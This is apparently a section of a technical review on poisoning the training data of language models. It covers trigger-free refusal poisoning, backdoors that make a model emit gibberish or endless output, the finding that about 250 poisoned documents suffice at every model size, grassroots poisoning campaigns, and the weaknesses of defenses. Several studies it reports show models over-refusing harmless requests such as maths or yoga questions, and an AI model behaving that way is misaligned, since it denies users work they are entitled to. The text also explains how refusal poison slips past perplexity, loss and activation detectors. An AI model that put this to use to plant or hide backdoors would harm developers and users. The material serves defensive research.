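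Selective refusal can do serious harm without much change in a model's average performance. A medical chatbot built on a model with 1% poisoned training data refused 23% of questions from South Asian patients but rarely refused patients of other ethnicities. In a résumé-screening test, also with 1% poisoned data, the system rejected 27% of suitable candidates from Stanford University and 2% of candidates from other universities with otherwise identical résumés.

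Al Mamun and colleagues obtained the most informative result about poisoning budgets by narrowing the target further, to questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy. Poisoning 0.2% of the data, or about 20 examples in a set of 10,000, produced refusal rates of 73% in Llama-2-7B and 76% in Llama-3.1-8B. A general instruction dataset contains very few questions on such a subject, so a handful of refusals can make up most of the examples about it. Swapped preference labels have a stronger effect for the same reason when an attacker concentrates them in one small group.

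Refusals spread over every kind of request have no such advantage, because normal answers to similar requests outnumber them everywhere. The 68% refusal rate at 2% poison is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effect of 2% general refusals. The training was also unusually long, as Al Mamun and colleagues report 100 passes through the data for the main experiment, compared with three in the OPT study.

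Some refusals did spread to other topics in federated learning, where several parties each train a copy of a shared model and send only their weight updates to a central server. When two of ten parties trained on poisoned data, the shared model refused 95% of requests about the Democratic Party and 13% of requests on other topics.

### Too much safety data

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of which were refusals of harmful requests. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the model much safer. With 2,000, which made up 9.1% of the data, the model showed what they call exaggerated safety on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

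All those training examples were legitimate, as the spam in the SpamBayes attack was. The damage was also hard to detect with other tests. Accuracy on three standard benchmarks differed by less than half a point between models trained with no safety examples and those trained with 2,000, and the models kept responding to general instructions. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the data lacked harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones, paired with proper answers, which could have taught the model when not to refuse.

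*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) tested that idea. A harmful request usually contains innocent parts, such as a polite opening or a mention of making a video, and safety training can teach a model to associate refusal with those parts too. (The paper calls them "refusal triggers", but unlike backdoor triggers, they are not planted.) The paper used GPT-4o to rewrite the harmful training requests so that only the innocent parts remained. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before safety training and 71.4% afterward, even though the training mix included ordinary instructions with normal answers. After training, it refused 45.4% of versions that shared less with the originals.

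They then compared two sources of harmless training examples. One was Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, from which they used about 22,000 examples. The other was a set of only 248 examples built from the innocent parts of the harmful requests. The table gives refusal rates in percent on school mathematics problems and on a hard set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones:

| Model and type of safety training | Math, before | Math, general data | Math, matched data | Look-alikes, before | Look-alikes, general data | Look-alikes, matched data |
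|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, supervised | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5, supervised | 0 | 30.4 | 0 | 10.4 | 99.6 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2, supervised, with a compliant opening before each refusal | 0.2 | 51.2 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 99.9 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.8 | 98.5 | 57.1 |

The 248 matched examples protected the models against learning to refuse benign requests far better than 22,000 general ones did, so the amount of clean data is a poor predictor of how well it protects. But the matched examples were worse at preserving refusals of harmful requests. On one test, the supervised Llama 3 model complied with 8.0% of these requests when trained with the matched examples and 1.4% when trained with the general ones.

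Work on linear classifiers suggested that harmless requests close to harmful ones would be affected first, and these results mostly agree. With general data, all four models refused nearly every look-alike, while refusals of mathematics ranged from none to almost all. But the supervised Llama 3 model refused 57% of everyday questions and an even larger share of math problems. It also refused 99.1% of database programming requests. Xue and colleagues point out that database commands include alarming words such as "drop" and "inject", but this doesn't explain the math refusals. They detected refusals by keyword, so some of the responses they counted may have been apologies followed by an answer.

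The figures cannot be converted into a poison rate. Xue and colleagues weighted the safety examples and the harmless examples separately in the loss, so the number of examples in each set does not show how strongly that set influenced the model. They also started from "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which other people had modified to refuse less.

Over-refusal also builds up during training. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) reports few unnecessary refusals early on and more as the model became safer. Because the same trend appeared with a training method that does not rely on refusal examples, the paper concludes that these examples do not cause over-refusal. A more cautious reading is that they are not the only cause, since Xue and colleagues greatly changed the refusal rate by changing what accompanied the refusals.

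### A single direction for refusal

Refusal may spread this easily partly because it takes very little text to start a refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) found that refusal words in safety data consistently fall within the first few tokens of the response. A model trained on such data mostly has to learn whether to begin with a refusal, since it can already write the rest.

The internal workings of chat models suggest something similar. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the average activations on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones:

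$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They repeated this at different layers and token positions and kept the difference that had the strongest effect on refusal and little other effect on the model. When they added $r$ to the activations at one layer, the models refused harmless instructions. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the component along $r$, the models stopped refusing harmful instructions. The pattern held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

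One simple internal change is enough to make these models refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself, and the yoga response fits that reading. They also warn that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

Later work broadly supports the finding. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) showed that linear classifiers can predict a refusal from middle-layer activations before the model produces any output, across several model families and sizes. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a model's learned refusal direction controlled whether it refused, while a random direction of the same size did not. But a single direction may not fully capture refusal. Al Mamun and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hildebrandt and others that found refusal to be nonlinear and multidimensional,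 and to differ between architectures and layers.

Arditi and colleagues changed the activations directly and did not poison any data, so their results don't measure how much training data it takes to teach refusal. It is reasonable to conjecture that an attacker needs few examples, because the examples only have to connect ordinary requests to a refusal mechanism that already exists.

Al Mamun and colleagues looked for such a direction in their poisoned Llama-2-7B. They subtracted the average activations on other topics from those on requests about the Democratic Party, and found that the party requests aligned strongly with the resulting direction. But the two sets of requests differed in subject as well as in whether the model refused them, so the direction may partly represent the topic. This makes the result weak evidence about refusal.

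### The argument that refusal is a small change

Al Mamun and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why an aligned model, one already trained to refuse harmful requests, should be easy to push into refusing others. They measure the size of a change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If a model refuses a given request with probability $p$ and the attacker wants to raise that to $\alpha$, the smallest possible change is

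$$D(\alpha \,\|\, p) = \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}.$$

Making refusal 90% likely requires a KL divergence from the original model of about 3.8 nats if the model already refuses 1% of the time, and about 8.0 nats if it refuses 0.01% of the time. A particular paragraph might start with a probability of $10^{-20}$, and making it 90% likely would require about 41 nats. If the attacker also wants the new answers to follow a particular pattern, the divergence increases by what Al Mamun and colleagues call the shaping term. Refusal avoids this increase because any refusal will do, so the model can use the wording it already favors.

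Al Mamun and colleagues' formulas are sound, but their conclusion is too broad. They state that refusal is the smaller change if it starts out at least as likely as the new type of answer, *or* if the shaping term is positive. The second condition is not sufficient, because a small positive shaping term does not make up the difference when refusal starts out much less likely than the new answer.

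A lot therefore depends on $p$, which may be very small for a harmless request to a model like Claude Fable 5.1. If the argument is right, teaching a model to over-refuse should get harder as developers remove unnecessary refusals, though nobody seems to have tested this. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities move, but not how many training examples it takes to move them.

The experimental support is limited too. Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100 prompts, once with refusals and once with unfamiliar answers, and the refusals required smaller changes to the weights. Llama 2 may be an especially favorable case. The chat version that Xue and colleagues used refused 22% of their rewritten harmless requests before any further training, so $p$ started well above zero.

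Prior safety training doesn't appear to be necessary either. OPT and the original Llama-7B are pretrained models not yet trained as assistants, and both learned to refuse during the poisoned instruction tuning. Llama-7B refused 88% of the targeted requests, barely less than Llama-2-7B. However, both training sets included some legitimate refusals, so the models could learn what a refusal looks like and misapply it in the same run. Refusals may simply be easy to learn because they are short and repetitive.

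### Comparison with the classical attacks

The budgets in these studies look contradictory until we put the counts, rates and training lengths side by side. The last row involves no attacker:

| Study | Examples that teach refusal | Share of training data | Passes through the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | 520 to 5,200 | 1% to 10% | 3 | New refusals on unseen questions |
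| Zhang and colleagues, no trigger | 10 | Apparently 100% | Not given | 57.4% of harmless prompts (GPT-3.5), 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Al Mamun and colleagues, broad topics | 200 | 2% | 100 in the main run | 68% of requests on the topic (Llama-2-7B) |
| Al Mamun and colleagues, narrow topic | About 20 | 0.2% | 100 in the main run | 73% of requests on the topic (Llama-2-7B) |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Up to 2,000 | 9.1% | Up to 4 | More than half of harmless look-alikes |

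The attackers who needed few poisoned examples either controlled the whole dataset or wanted refusals on one subject. The studies that sought broad refusal by poisoning a minority of the data used rates of 1% to 10%, much like the classical attacks on spam filters and image classifiers. However, the attacker now needs to know much less. The strong attacks on image classifiers needed gradients, but none of the three refusal studies computed gradients to make its poison. An off-the-shelf language model can write a refusal, and the same refusal can serve as poison for any victim model.

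These attackers want the model to give one well-formed response, a refusal, which is a narrower aim than in most classical work. Other attacks on language models produce garbled or endless text. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes had an equally specific result, but its very long emails stood out. The refusals in the OPT study were ordinary, readable text, and Al Mamun and colleagues report that several detectors missed theirs.

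TextCloak's poison was readable too, but there is no evidence that its damage spreads to other kinds of request. Refusals in the OPT study carried over to instructions from a different source, and safety data about crime and violence made one model refuse school mathematics. But the topic attack left about 98% of unrelated requests unaffected. The difference seems to come largely from the examples with normal answers. Al Mamun and colleagues included answers that showed where the target group ended, while the general instructions in the Xue experiments left that boundary vague.

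### Newer models

No published study appears to test refusal poisoning without a trigger on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest victims in the three attack studies, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both date from 2024. The recent poisoning benchmarks and defenses have other targets:

- *ToxScreen* (2026) covers four attack aims. The one that concerns refusal runs in the opposite direction and teaches a model to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger appears.
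- *PoisonForge* uses no trigger phrase, but its attacks insert chosen content into answers for a particular task.
- *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) tests a defense against poisoned refusals, all of them tied to a trigger.

The few comparisons between generations of models give mixed results. GPT-4o resisted ten refusals that badly damaged GPT-3.5, but Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often than Llama-2-7B under the same topic attack, at poisoning rates of both 2% and 0.2%. Shu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B resisted low rates of brand-name poisoning better than the original Llama-7B, but they did not repeat the refusal attack on either.

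## Poisoning that breaks a language model's output

Poisoning can also make a model write gibberish or repeat a word thousands of times, which nobody would mistake for caution. Researchers can detect such output automatically, even in a model that has only been pretrained. This has let them test poisoning at a much larger scale than the refusal studies did, and ask whether an attacker needs a certain share of the training data or just a certain number of examples. The answer depends heavily on whether the attack uses a trigger, and nearly all of these attacks do.

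### One phrase, many tasks

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model fail at any task whenever the input contained a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond". They trained Tk-Instruct models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on 756 tasks, then tested them on 119 tasks of kinds not in the training data. They chose their poisoned examples using a rough approximation based on word counts, because calculating gradients through the training run would have taken too much compute for models this large.

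When the poisoned answers consisted of the trigger phrase itself, adding the phrase to test inputs lowered scores on the held-out tasks by an average of 39.3 points. When the answers were random words, scores fell by 20.0 points. A clean model lost 8.1 points in the same kind of test, because changing a name in the input can make the reference answer wrong. Poisoning therefore accounts for roughly 31 points of the first drop and 12 points of the second.

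The models often failed in a different way from the one in the training data. Many responses to triggered inputs were a single character or empty, and the average length was 2 characters, compared with 27 for the clean model. On inputs without the trigger phrase, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the clean model 46.2, so there was no sign of general damage.

Poisoning did much more damage when it was spread over more tasks. Wan and colleagues kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied the number of tasks they covered. With 2 poisoned tasks, the average drop was 10.6 points, barely more than the clean model's. With 18 tasks, it ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs, and with 36 it was always between 42.9 and 46.0. This is probably because a model can learn odd answers in two tasks as a peculiarity of those tasks, whereas the main thing that odd answers in 36 tasks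 have in common is the phrase.

In a simpler experiment, Wan and colleagues taught models to judge negative text as positive if it contained the phrase. With 100 mislabeled examples, about 2% of the training data, a model misjudged 92.8% of such texts. It misjudged 55.6% with 100 clean-label poisons and 77.6% with 400. Larger models were more vulnerable here, but in the experiment on arbitrary tasks the largest model lost the least, 25.0 points. Both experiments kept the amount of clean data fixed, so they can't separate the effect of poison count from that of poison rate.

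### Answers that do not end

An attacker can also reduce availability by making a model's answers so long that they tie up the provider's computers. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's public service on ten examples, one of them poisoned. The attack cost less than a dollar. When they asked the poisoned models to repeat something a given number of times, both always ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens. Versions fine-tuned on ten clean examples averaged 489 and 584 tokens.

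On two sets of ordinary instructions, the length and quality of the answers hardly changed, so the request for repetition works much like a trigger. Other users would be affected only if enough of these requests slowed the whole service. Poisoned examples built around long articles or source code did not produce endless answers, even when the test repeated the instructions from training.

The phrase "a single poisoned sample" makes the attack sound smaller than it was. The set had only ten examples, so the poison rate was 10%, and the models went through the data five times. Gao and colleagues also tried three and five poisoned examples, but always in a set of ten, so these results don't show what one would do among ten thousand good ones. Both models date from 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

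### 250 documents at every size

Researchers have to vary the amount of clean data to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, did this on a large scale. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave each one 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The models learned from these documents to write gibberish after a trigger.

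Poisoning the training data with 250 documents was enough to degrade the output of models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. Success was measured by how much the perplexity of a model's output rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and with 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200 in all the models. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and the standard amount here was about 20 tokens per parameter, so a fixed number of documents made up a smaller share of the larger models' data. The attack still worked on those models, which indicates that the poison rate did not decide success.

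A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. Their share of the training data was tiny:

| Model | Training tokens | Share of tokens from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the standard data | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 0.00030% |
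| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poison rate differs by a factor of 43 between the top and bottom rows, with little difference in the result.

Smaller experiments produced similar results. The researchers resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The pattern was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

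The poisoned models wrote gibberish after the trigger and coherent text without it. The attacker in the paper wants this, since an obvious general decline would reveal the backdoor. In the Pythia experiments, even a phrase resembling the trigger usually had no effect. People often misread the result as showing that 250 documents can make a language model worse in general. The experiments tested backdoor attacks and did not measure how many documents an availability attacker would need.

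The paper also leaves open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training stages that turn a model into an assistant. The attack slowly weakened as the Pythia model continued training on clean text. More complicated behaviors might also need more poison than producing gibberish or switching languages.

### Why a trigger changes the arithmetic

As with swapped preference labels, what matters is the poison rate among the examples that the model treats as alike. If a dataset has $n$ poisoned examples and $N$ clean ones, and a share $s$ of the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, that rate is

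$$\frac{n}{n + sN}.$$

If the trigger never appears in clean data, $s$ is zero, so more clean data cannot dilute the poison. The attacker only needs enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the association, which took somewhere between 100 and 250 documents in the pretraining experiments.

If the attacker wants the model to fail on everything, $s$ is close to 1, and $n$ has to grow in proportion to $N$. Attacks on a narrow topic fall in between. If 0.1% of the clean examples concern the topic, 20 poisoned examples make up two thirds of the data about it when there are 10,000 clean examples in total, but only 2% when there are a million.

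The formula is only a rough guide, because models have no sharp boundary between similar and dissimilar examples, but it fits a detail of the Llama experiment. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, and the model learned to refuse these requests. The data they increased a hundredfold were harmless instructions, which had little bearing on how to answer a harmful request with the trigger.

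The difference matters most at the scale of pretraining. If an attack without a trigger needed 1% of 260 billion tokens, it would take about 1.5 million documents of the length used in the experiment. Nobody appears to have tested whether the number of documents needed for general damage grows in proportion to the training data, because the large experiments all used triggers.

### Damage that stays in one task

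*PoisonForge* is a useful test of this reasoning because its attacks need no trigger phrase. Each attack is meant to make a model use a chosen kind of word, such as a year or a country name, in its answers to one creative writing task. The main task was writing a poem from a title. The training data consisted of 10 poisoned examples of that task and 1,000 clean examples from 20 other tasks.

Eleven of the 12 models included the planted content in more than 70% of their poems when each was in the most vulnerable of its 16 configurations. The twelfth, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1%. The average over all configurations was 38.8% for poems, and 22.0% and 12.3% for two story-writing tasks.

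The clean examples all came from other tasks, so every poem in the training data was poisoned and the task itself acted as a trigger. The usual description of this as a 1% attack is therefore correct but a little misleading. A real dataset with many ordinary poems would probably be harder to poison this way.

The planted content rarely leaked into other tasks, appearing in 0.47% of answers on average across 50 of them. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B averaged more than 0.5%, and the worst single configuration reached 6.6%. The models also did more than memorize the poisoned answers. In one set of attacks, the 10 poisoned examples mentioned 7 different years, but the trained models used an average of 39 different years. They had learned a general rule about years but applied it almost only to the poisoned task.

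Such containment is ideal for an attacker who wants to stay hidden but an obstacle for one who wants to make the whole model worse, because poisoning one task mostly damages that task. Wan and colleagues made failures spread to new kinds of task, but only by poisoning many tasks with examples that shared a phrase. An availability attacker has no such phrase and would have to outweigh clean examples in one area after another.

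Other poison may not stay so well contained. The leakage test in *PoisonForge* checks only for the planted words, so it would miss other kinds of deterioration, although the standard benchmarks would catch some of them. How far poison spreads probably also depends on the behavior it plants. A particular year fits naturally into a story but looks out of place in a translation, whereas a refusal can follow any request. In the OPT study, poisoned refusals did carry over to unfamiliar instructions.

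The training method also mattered. With the same ten poisoned examples, the average success rate was 43.1% for LoRA adapters and 4.7% for full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's parameters. The paper's explanation is that updating everything dilutes the poison, but the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, which could account for some or all of the gap. Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the training data was enough to predict the result.

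### Junk text without a trigger

Experiments with junk text in pretraining data are closer to availability poisoning, since they measure how well a model handles ordinary text. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models of GPT-2's size (124 million parameters) on 8 billion tokens of web text with random tokens mixed in. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when random tokens made up 5% of the data and by about 1% when they made up 20%. Training did not collapse at the 20% level.

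At 5%, the added noise came to roughly 420 million tokens, about a thousand times as much gibberish as the 250 poisoned documents contained. It had almost no effect on ordinary text. The two results are consistent because the gibberish follows a recognizable cue in both cases. The cue was the trigger in the backdoor experiment, and here it is the preceding noise. A model can learn that noise follows noise without changing its predictions about normal sentences.

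Ru and colleagues make a similar argument mathematically. They assume that clean text and noise never overlap. Let $p_c$ be the probability that a cleanly trained model typically gives to the correct next token in clean text, and $p_n$ the probability it gives in noise. Suppose that lowering $p_c$ by a small amount raises $p_n$ by only $1/k$ of that amount. Then fitting the noise at the expense of clean text reduces the total loss only if the noise makes up more than

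$$\frac{k p_n}{p_c + k p_n}$$

of the data. Below that share, the best model for the mixture is also the best one for clean text. Summarizing a whole dataset with one probability is crude, but the argument explains why the damage can be much smaller than the share of noise.

The effect on practical tasks was small and irregular. Ru and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' features and tested them on four datasets. Average accuracy was 71.2% with no noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. Noise concentrated on a narrow range of tokens raised the loss less than ordinary random noise but lowered average accuracy to 69.8%. That drop disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier.

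*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* looks at how the damage grows with the poison rate $\varepsilon$. It compares poisoned and clean models by the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, and finds that

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a,$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Under standard smoothness assumptions, $a$ should be 2. A small amount of poison shifts the best parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Clean training has already brought the model to the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, where the loss rises with the square of the distance. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 10 should then cut the damage by a factor of 100.

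The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so the smooth account is incomplete. The paper proposes that rare examples carry much of the useful information in language data. Limiting the influence of extreme examples during training protects the model from poison but also loses some of the information in rare clean examples. In a simplified regression model, this trade-off gives an exponent of $2 - 2/q$ when data are plentiful and $q/(q+2)$ when they are limited relative to the number of parameters, where a lower $q$ means more extreme examples.

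If $q$ is 4, for instance, the exponents are 1.5 and 0.67, so a tenfold cut in the poison rate reduces the damage by a factor of about 32 in the first case and only about 5 in the second. Small amounts of poison could therefore do more harm than the smooth theory predicts from experiments at high rates, though the link to real language models is still a hypothesis.

This study examined overall decline, so it used higher poison rates than backdoor research does. It compared models trained on equal amounts of text, so the poison count and the poison rate rose together, and the experiments cannot show which one mattered.

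### Campaigns to poison AI

Some people are now trying to damage language models. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. The data is code with logic errors and other bugs. On the project's website, its members call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they intend to damage it. An anonymous participant said that the members work for major US AI companies. It was unclear how many sites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily filter out the bad code.

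According to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the project was inspired by the October 2025 paper on 250 documents. The article says the paper showed that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality", which is the misreading discussed above. Buggy code has no trigger to set it apart, and it competes with all the working code in the training data. In *Train in Vain*, a 10% poison rate clearly harmed the code models, but that would be a very large share for volunteers to supply.

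Other efforts rely on gibberish. Nepenthes, an earlier program described in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages and can feed them automatically generated babble. The noise experiments suggest this babble would do little harm to a model even if nobody filtered it out. But it imitates the word patterns of real text, so it may be harder for a model to separate from clean data than random tokens are.

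By August 2026, a broader movement was trying to feed future AI systems bad information until they became less useful, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members post false stories for AI companies to collect. For a time, the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated their invented claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire.

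In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a made-up article about being a champion hot dog eater. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours, which is much too fast for a developer to have retrained a model on it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of training-data poisoning. Search tools often give a language model current web pages to summarize, so a false page can affect an answer without changing the model.

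Nobody appears to have published a measurement showing that one of these campaigns made a deployed model worse in general. Such an effect would be hard to isolate because developers change their data, training methods and filters between versions, and outsiders can't compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the poison.

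## Filtering, testing and retraining as defenses

Developers can respond to poisoning by removing suspicious examples before training, or by finding and repairing the damage afterward. Both approaches have protected some classifiers, but they depend on the poison or its effects looking unusual, and a polite refusal often looks normal.

### Removing points far from the rest

The simplest kind of sanitization removes outliers. Suppose a developer has 95 clean measurements that average 0, and an attacker adds five with a value of 20. The mean of all 100 is then 1. If the developer discards anything more than 3 away from 0, this removes the five points and the mean returns to 0. An attacker who expects this limit can use values of 3 instead, but those shift the mean by only 0.15. The filter therefore limits the harm poison can do even when it fails to remove any.

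In practice, the developer doesn't know the true center and has to estimate it from the poisoned data. Let $p$ be the poison rate and $r$ the distance limit. If the filter removes no clean points, the poison can hold the estimated mean at a value $c$ that satisfies $c = p(c + r)$, which gives

$$c = \frac{pr}{1-p}.$$

At a poison rate of 5%, the shift is 0.16 instead of 0.15, so the error in the center hardly matters. At 40%, the shift is 2.0 instead of 1.2, because the poison also moves the center from which the developer measures distance.

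A larger problem is that real data have many features. If there are $d$ independent features, each with a spread of 1, a typical clean example lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the center. For emails described by 10,000 word counts, a filter's distance limit would have to be about 100. If 5% of the data were poison placed at that distance in a single direction, it could shift the mean by 5, although clean examples vary by only about 1 in that direction.

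Koh, Steinhardt and Liang developed three attacks that could get past a broad range of common filters, including ones based on an example's nearest neighbors, its training loss, and how well it fits the main patterns of variation in the data. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a classifier's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. Older attacks, which did not take the filters into account, failed to get past them.

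The filters probably still helped. In the tests by Suya and colleagues, the best attack on a linear classifier raised the Enron error by about 32 points at the same ratio of poisoned to clean emails, compared with 21 points here. The experiments differed in other ways, however. Constraints on the poison helped far more in the attack on pretrained image networks, where requiring realistic images prevented most of the damage. A filter's value therefore depends on how much damage an attacker can do with data that look normal.

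### Why refusals are not outliers

A common way to look for unusual text is to measure its perplexity. For a response with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, this is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would have a perplexity of around 32,000 or more, so a filter can easily remove that kind of gibberish.

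In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, the poisoned refusals had a lower perplexity than the clean responses (3.68 against 3.90), so a filter that removed the text with the highest perplexity would, if anything, remove more good answers than refusals. This is not very surprising, because one language model wrote the refusals and another measured their perplexity. The clean training data also contained some refusals, so the style was not unusual.

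Comparing each response with its instruction doesn't help much either. The tailored refusals averaged 0.59 on a score of how closely the two matched in meaning, and the clean responses averaged 0.62. A single fixed refusal sentence scored only 0.04, so this check would catch an attacker who used the same refusal for every instruction.

The refusals did stand out as a group. Shu and colleagues measured this with MAUVE, which compares the overall distributions of two sets of texts and equals 1 when they match. The refusals scored 0.34 against the original answers, while responses with an inserted brand name scored 0.80. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned cannot run this comparison on the poison alone, but could run it separately on each contributor's data.

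Language models can also judge the quality of each response. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 gave clean responses an average of 8.07 and refusals produced by the same method as the poison an average of 4.36. Shu and colleagues still consider the attack hard to detect, because the scores for clean responses varied widely (standard deviation 3.09). If the scores followed a bell curve, which is only a rough approximation, discarding everything below 4.36 would remove half the refusals and about 12% of the clean responses, lowering a 10% poison rate only to about 6%.

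A more direct filter would use a language model to flag responses that refuse harmless requests. Shu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo in nearly this way to count refusals in the poisoned models' output, and its labels largely agreed with their own. They did not try this on the training data and left the design of filters to future work.

Such a filter seems promising, but it would have to tell false excuses from true ones. A model without internet access can rightly decline a question about today's weather, but the same excuse is false if the question is which US state is largest. The judge might also mistake harmless requests for harmful ones, especially when they resemble the harmful requests that models are trained to refuse, a resemblance that already causes over-refusal. Wrongly removing ordinary answers would do little harm, since a dataset of 52,000 examples can spare a few hundred,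 but removing legitimate refusals would matter more because safety training depends on them.

### Filtering by training loss

Filtering by loss is closely related to filtering by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. To filter by loss, however, the developer first trains a model on the suspicious dataset, then discards the examples it fits worst. This should work well against mislabeled examples, which contradict what the model learns from the rest of the data.

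Wan and colleagues tested filtering by loss against the 100 mislabeled examples in their attack on sentiment classification. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters for two epochs and ranked the training examples by loss. Discarding the 6.3% with the highest loss removed half of the poison. A model retrained on the remaining data misjudged 35.2% of the texts with the trigger, compared with 92.8% without filtering, and its validation accuracy fell by 3.0%.

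The timing made an enormous difference. To remove half of the poison, they had to discard this much of the training set:

| Model used to measure the loss | Training data discarded |
|---|---|
| Not yet fine-tuned | 22.4% |
| Fine-tuned for 2 epochs | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuned for 6 epochs | 53.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model has a high loss on many clean examples as well as on the poisoned ones. After six epochs, it has learned the poisoned ones so well that their loss is no longer high.

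Wan and colleagues also found that training for less time helped, because the model learned its ordinary tasks faster than it learned the poison. Stopping after two epochs instead of ten reduced the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4% and lowered validation accuracy by 4.5%. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the success rate to 29.9%, but accuracy fell by 8.0%. A developer who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned would have to accept these losses as a precaution.

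Al Mamun and colleagues tested loss filtering against poisoned examples containing refusals about a chosen topic. They trained Llama-7B for six epochs on 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and discarded the half with the highest loss. This removed 48 of the poisoned examples. Discarding half the data at random would remove about 50, give or take five, so the filter did no better than chance.

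They suggest that refusals have a low loss because an aligned model already knows how to refuse. This fits the experiment poorly, since Llama-7B had no earlier safety training. Training for six epochs is a simpler explanation for the low loss. At the same point in training, Wan and colleagues' filter was also no better than chance, even though their poison was mislabeled examples. Loss filtering may well fail against refusals because they are short and predictable, but a convincing test would measure the loss after one or two epochs.

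### Detectors that inspect the model

A developer can look for signs of poisoning in the trained model instead of checking the data. This would be especially useful to someone who downloads an adapter and never sees its training data.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested a detector that classifies LoRA adapters as benign or malicious from their weights. Its training examples included refusal-poisoned adapters, though these targeted different topics from the ones in the test. The detector flagged adapters poisoned in other ways but labeled all ten refusal-poisoned ones benign. The sample is small enough that a detector that catches a quarter of such adapters would miss all ten about 6% of the time. Some of the adapters were also trained on data with as little as 0.1% poison, which may not have changed their behavior much.

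In tests, detectors based on the model's activations were 98% to 100% accurate against attacks with a trigger phrase, but their reported accuracy against the refusal attack on Llama-2-7B was only 5% to 13%.

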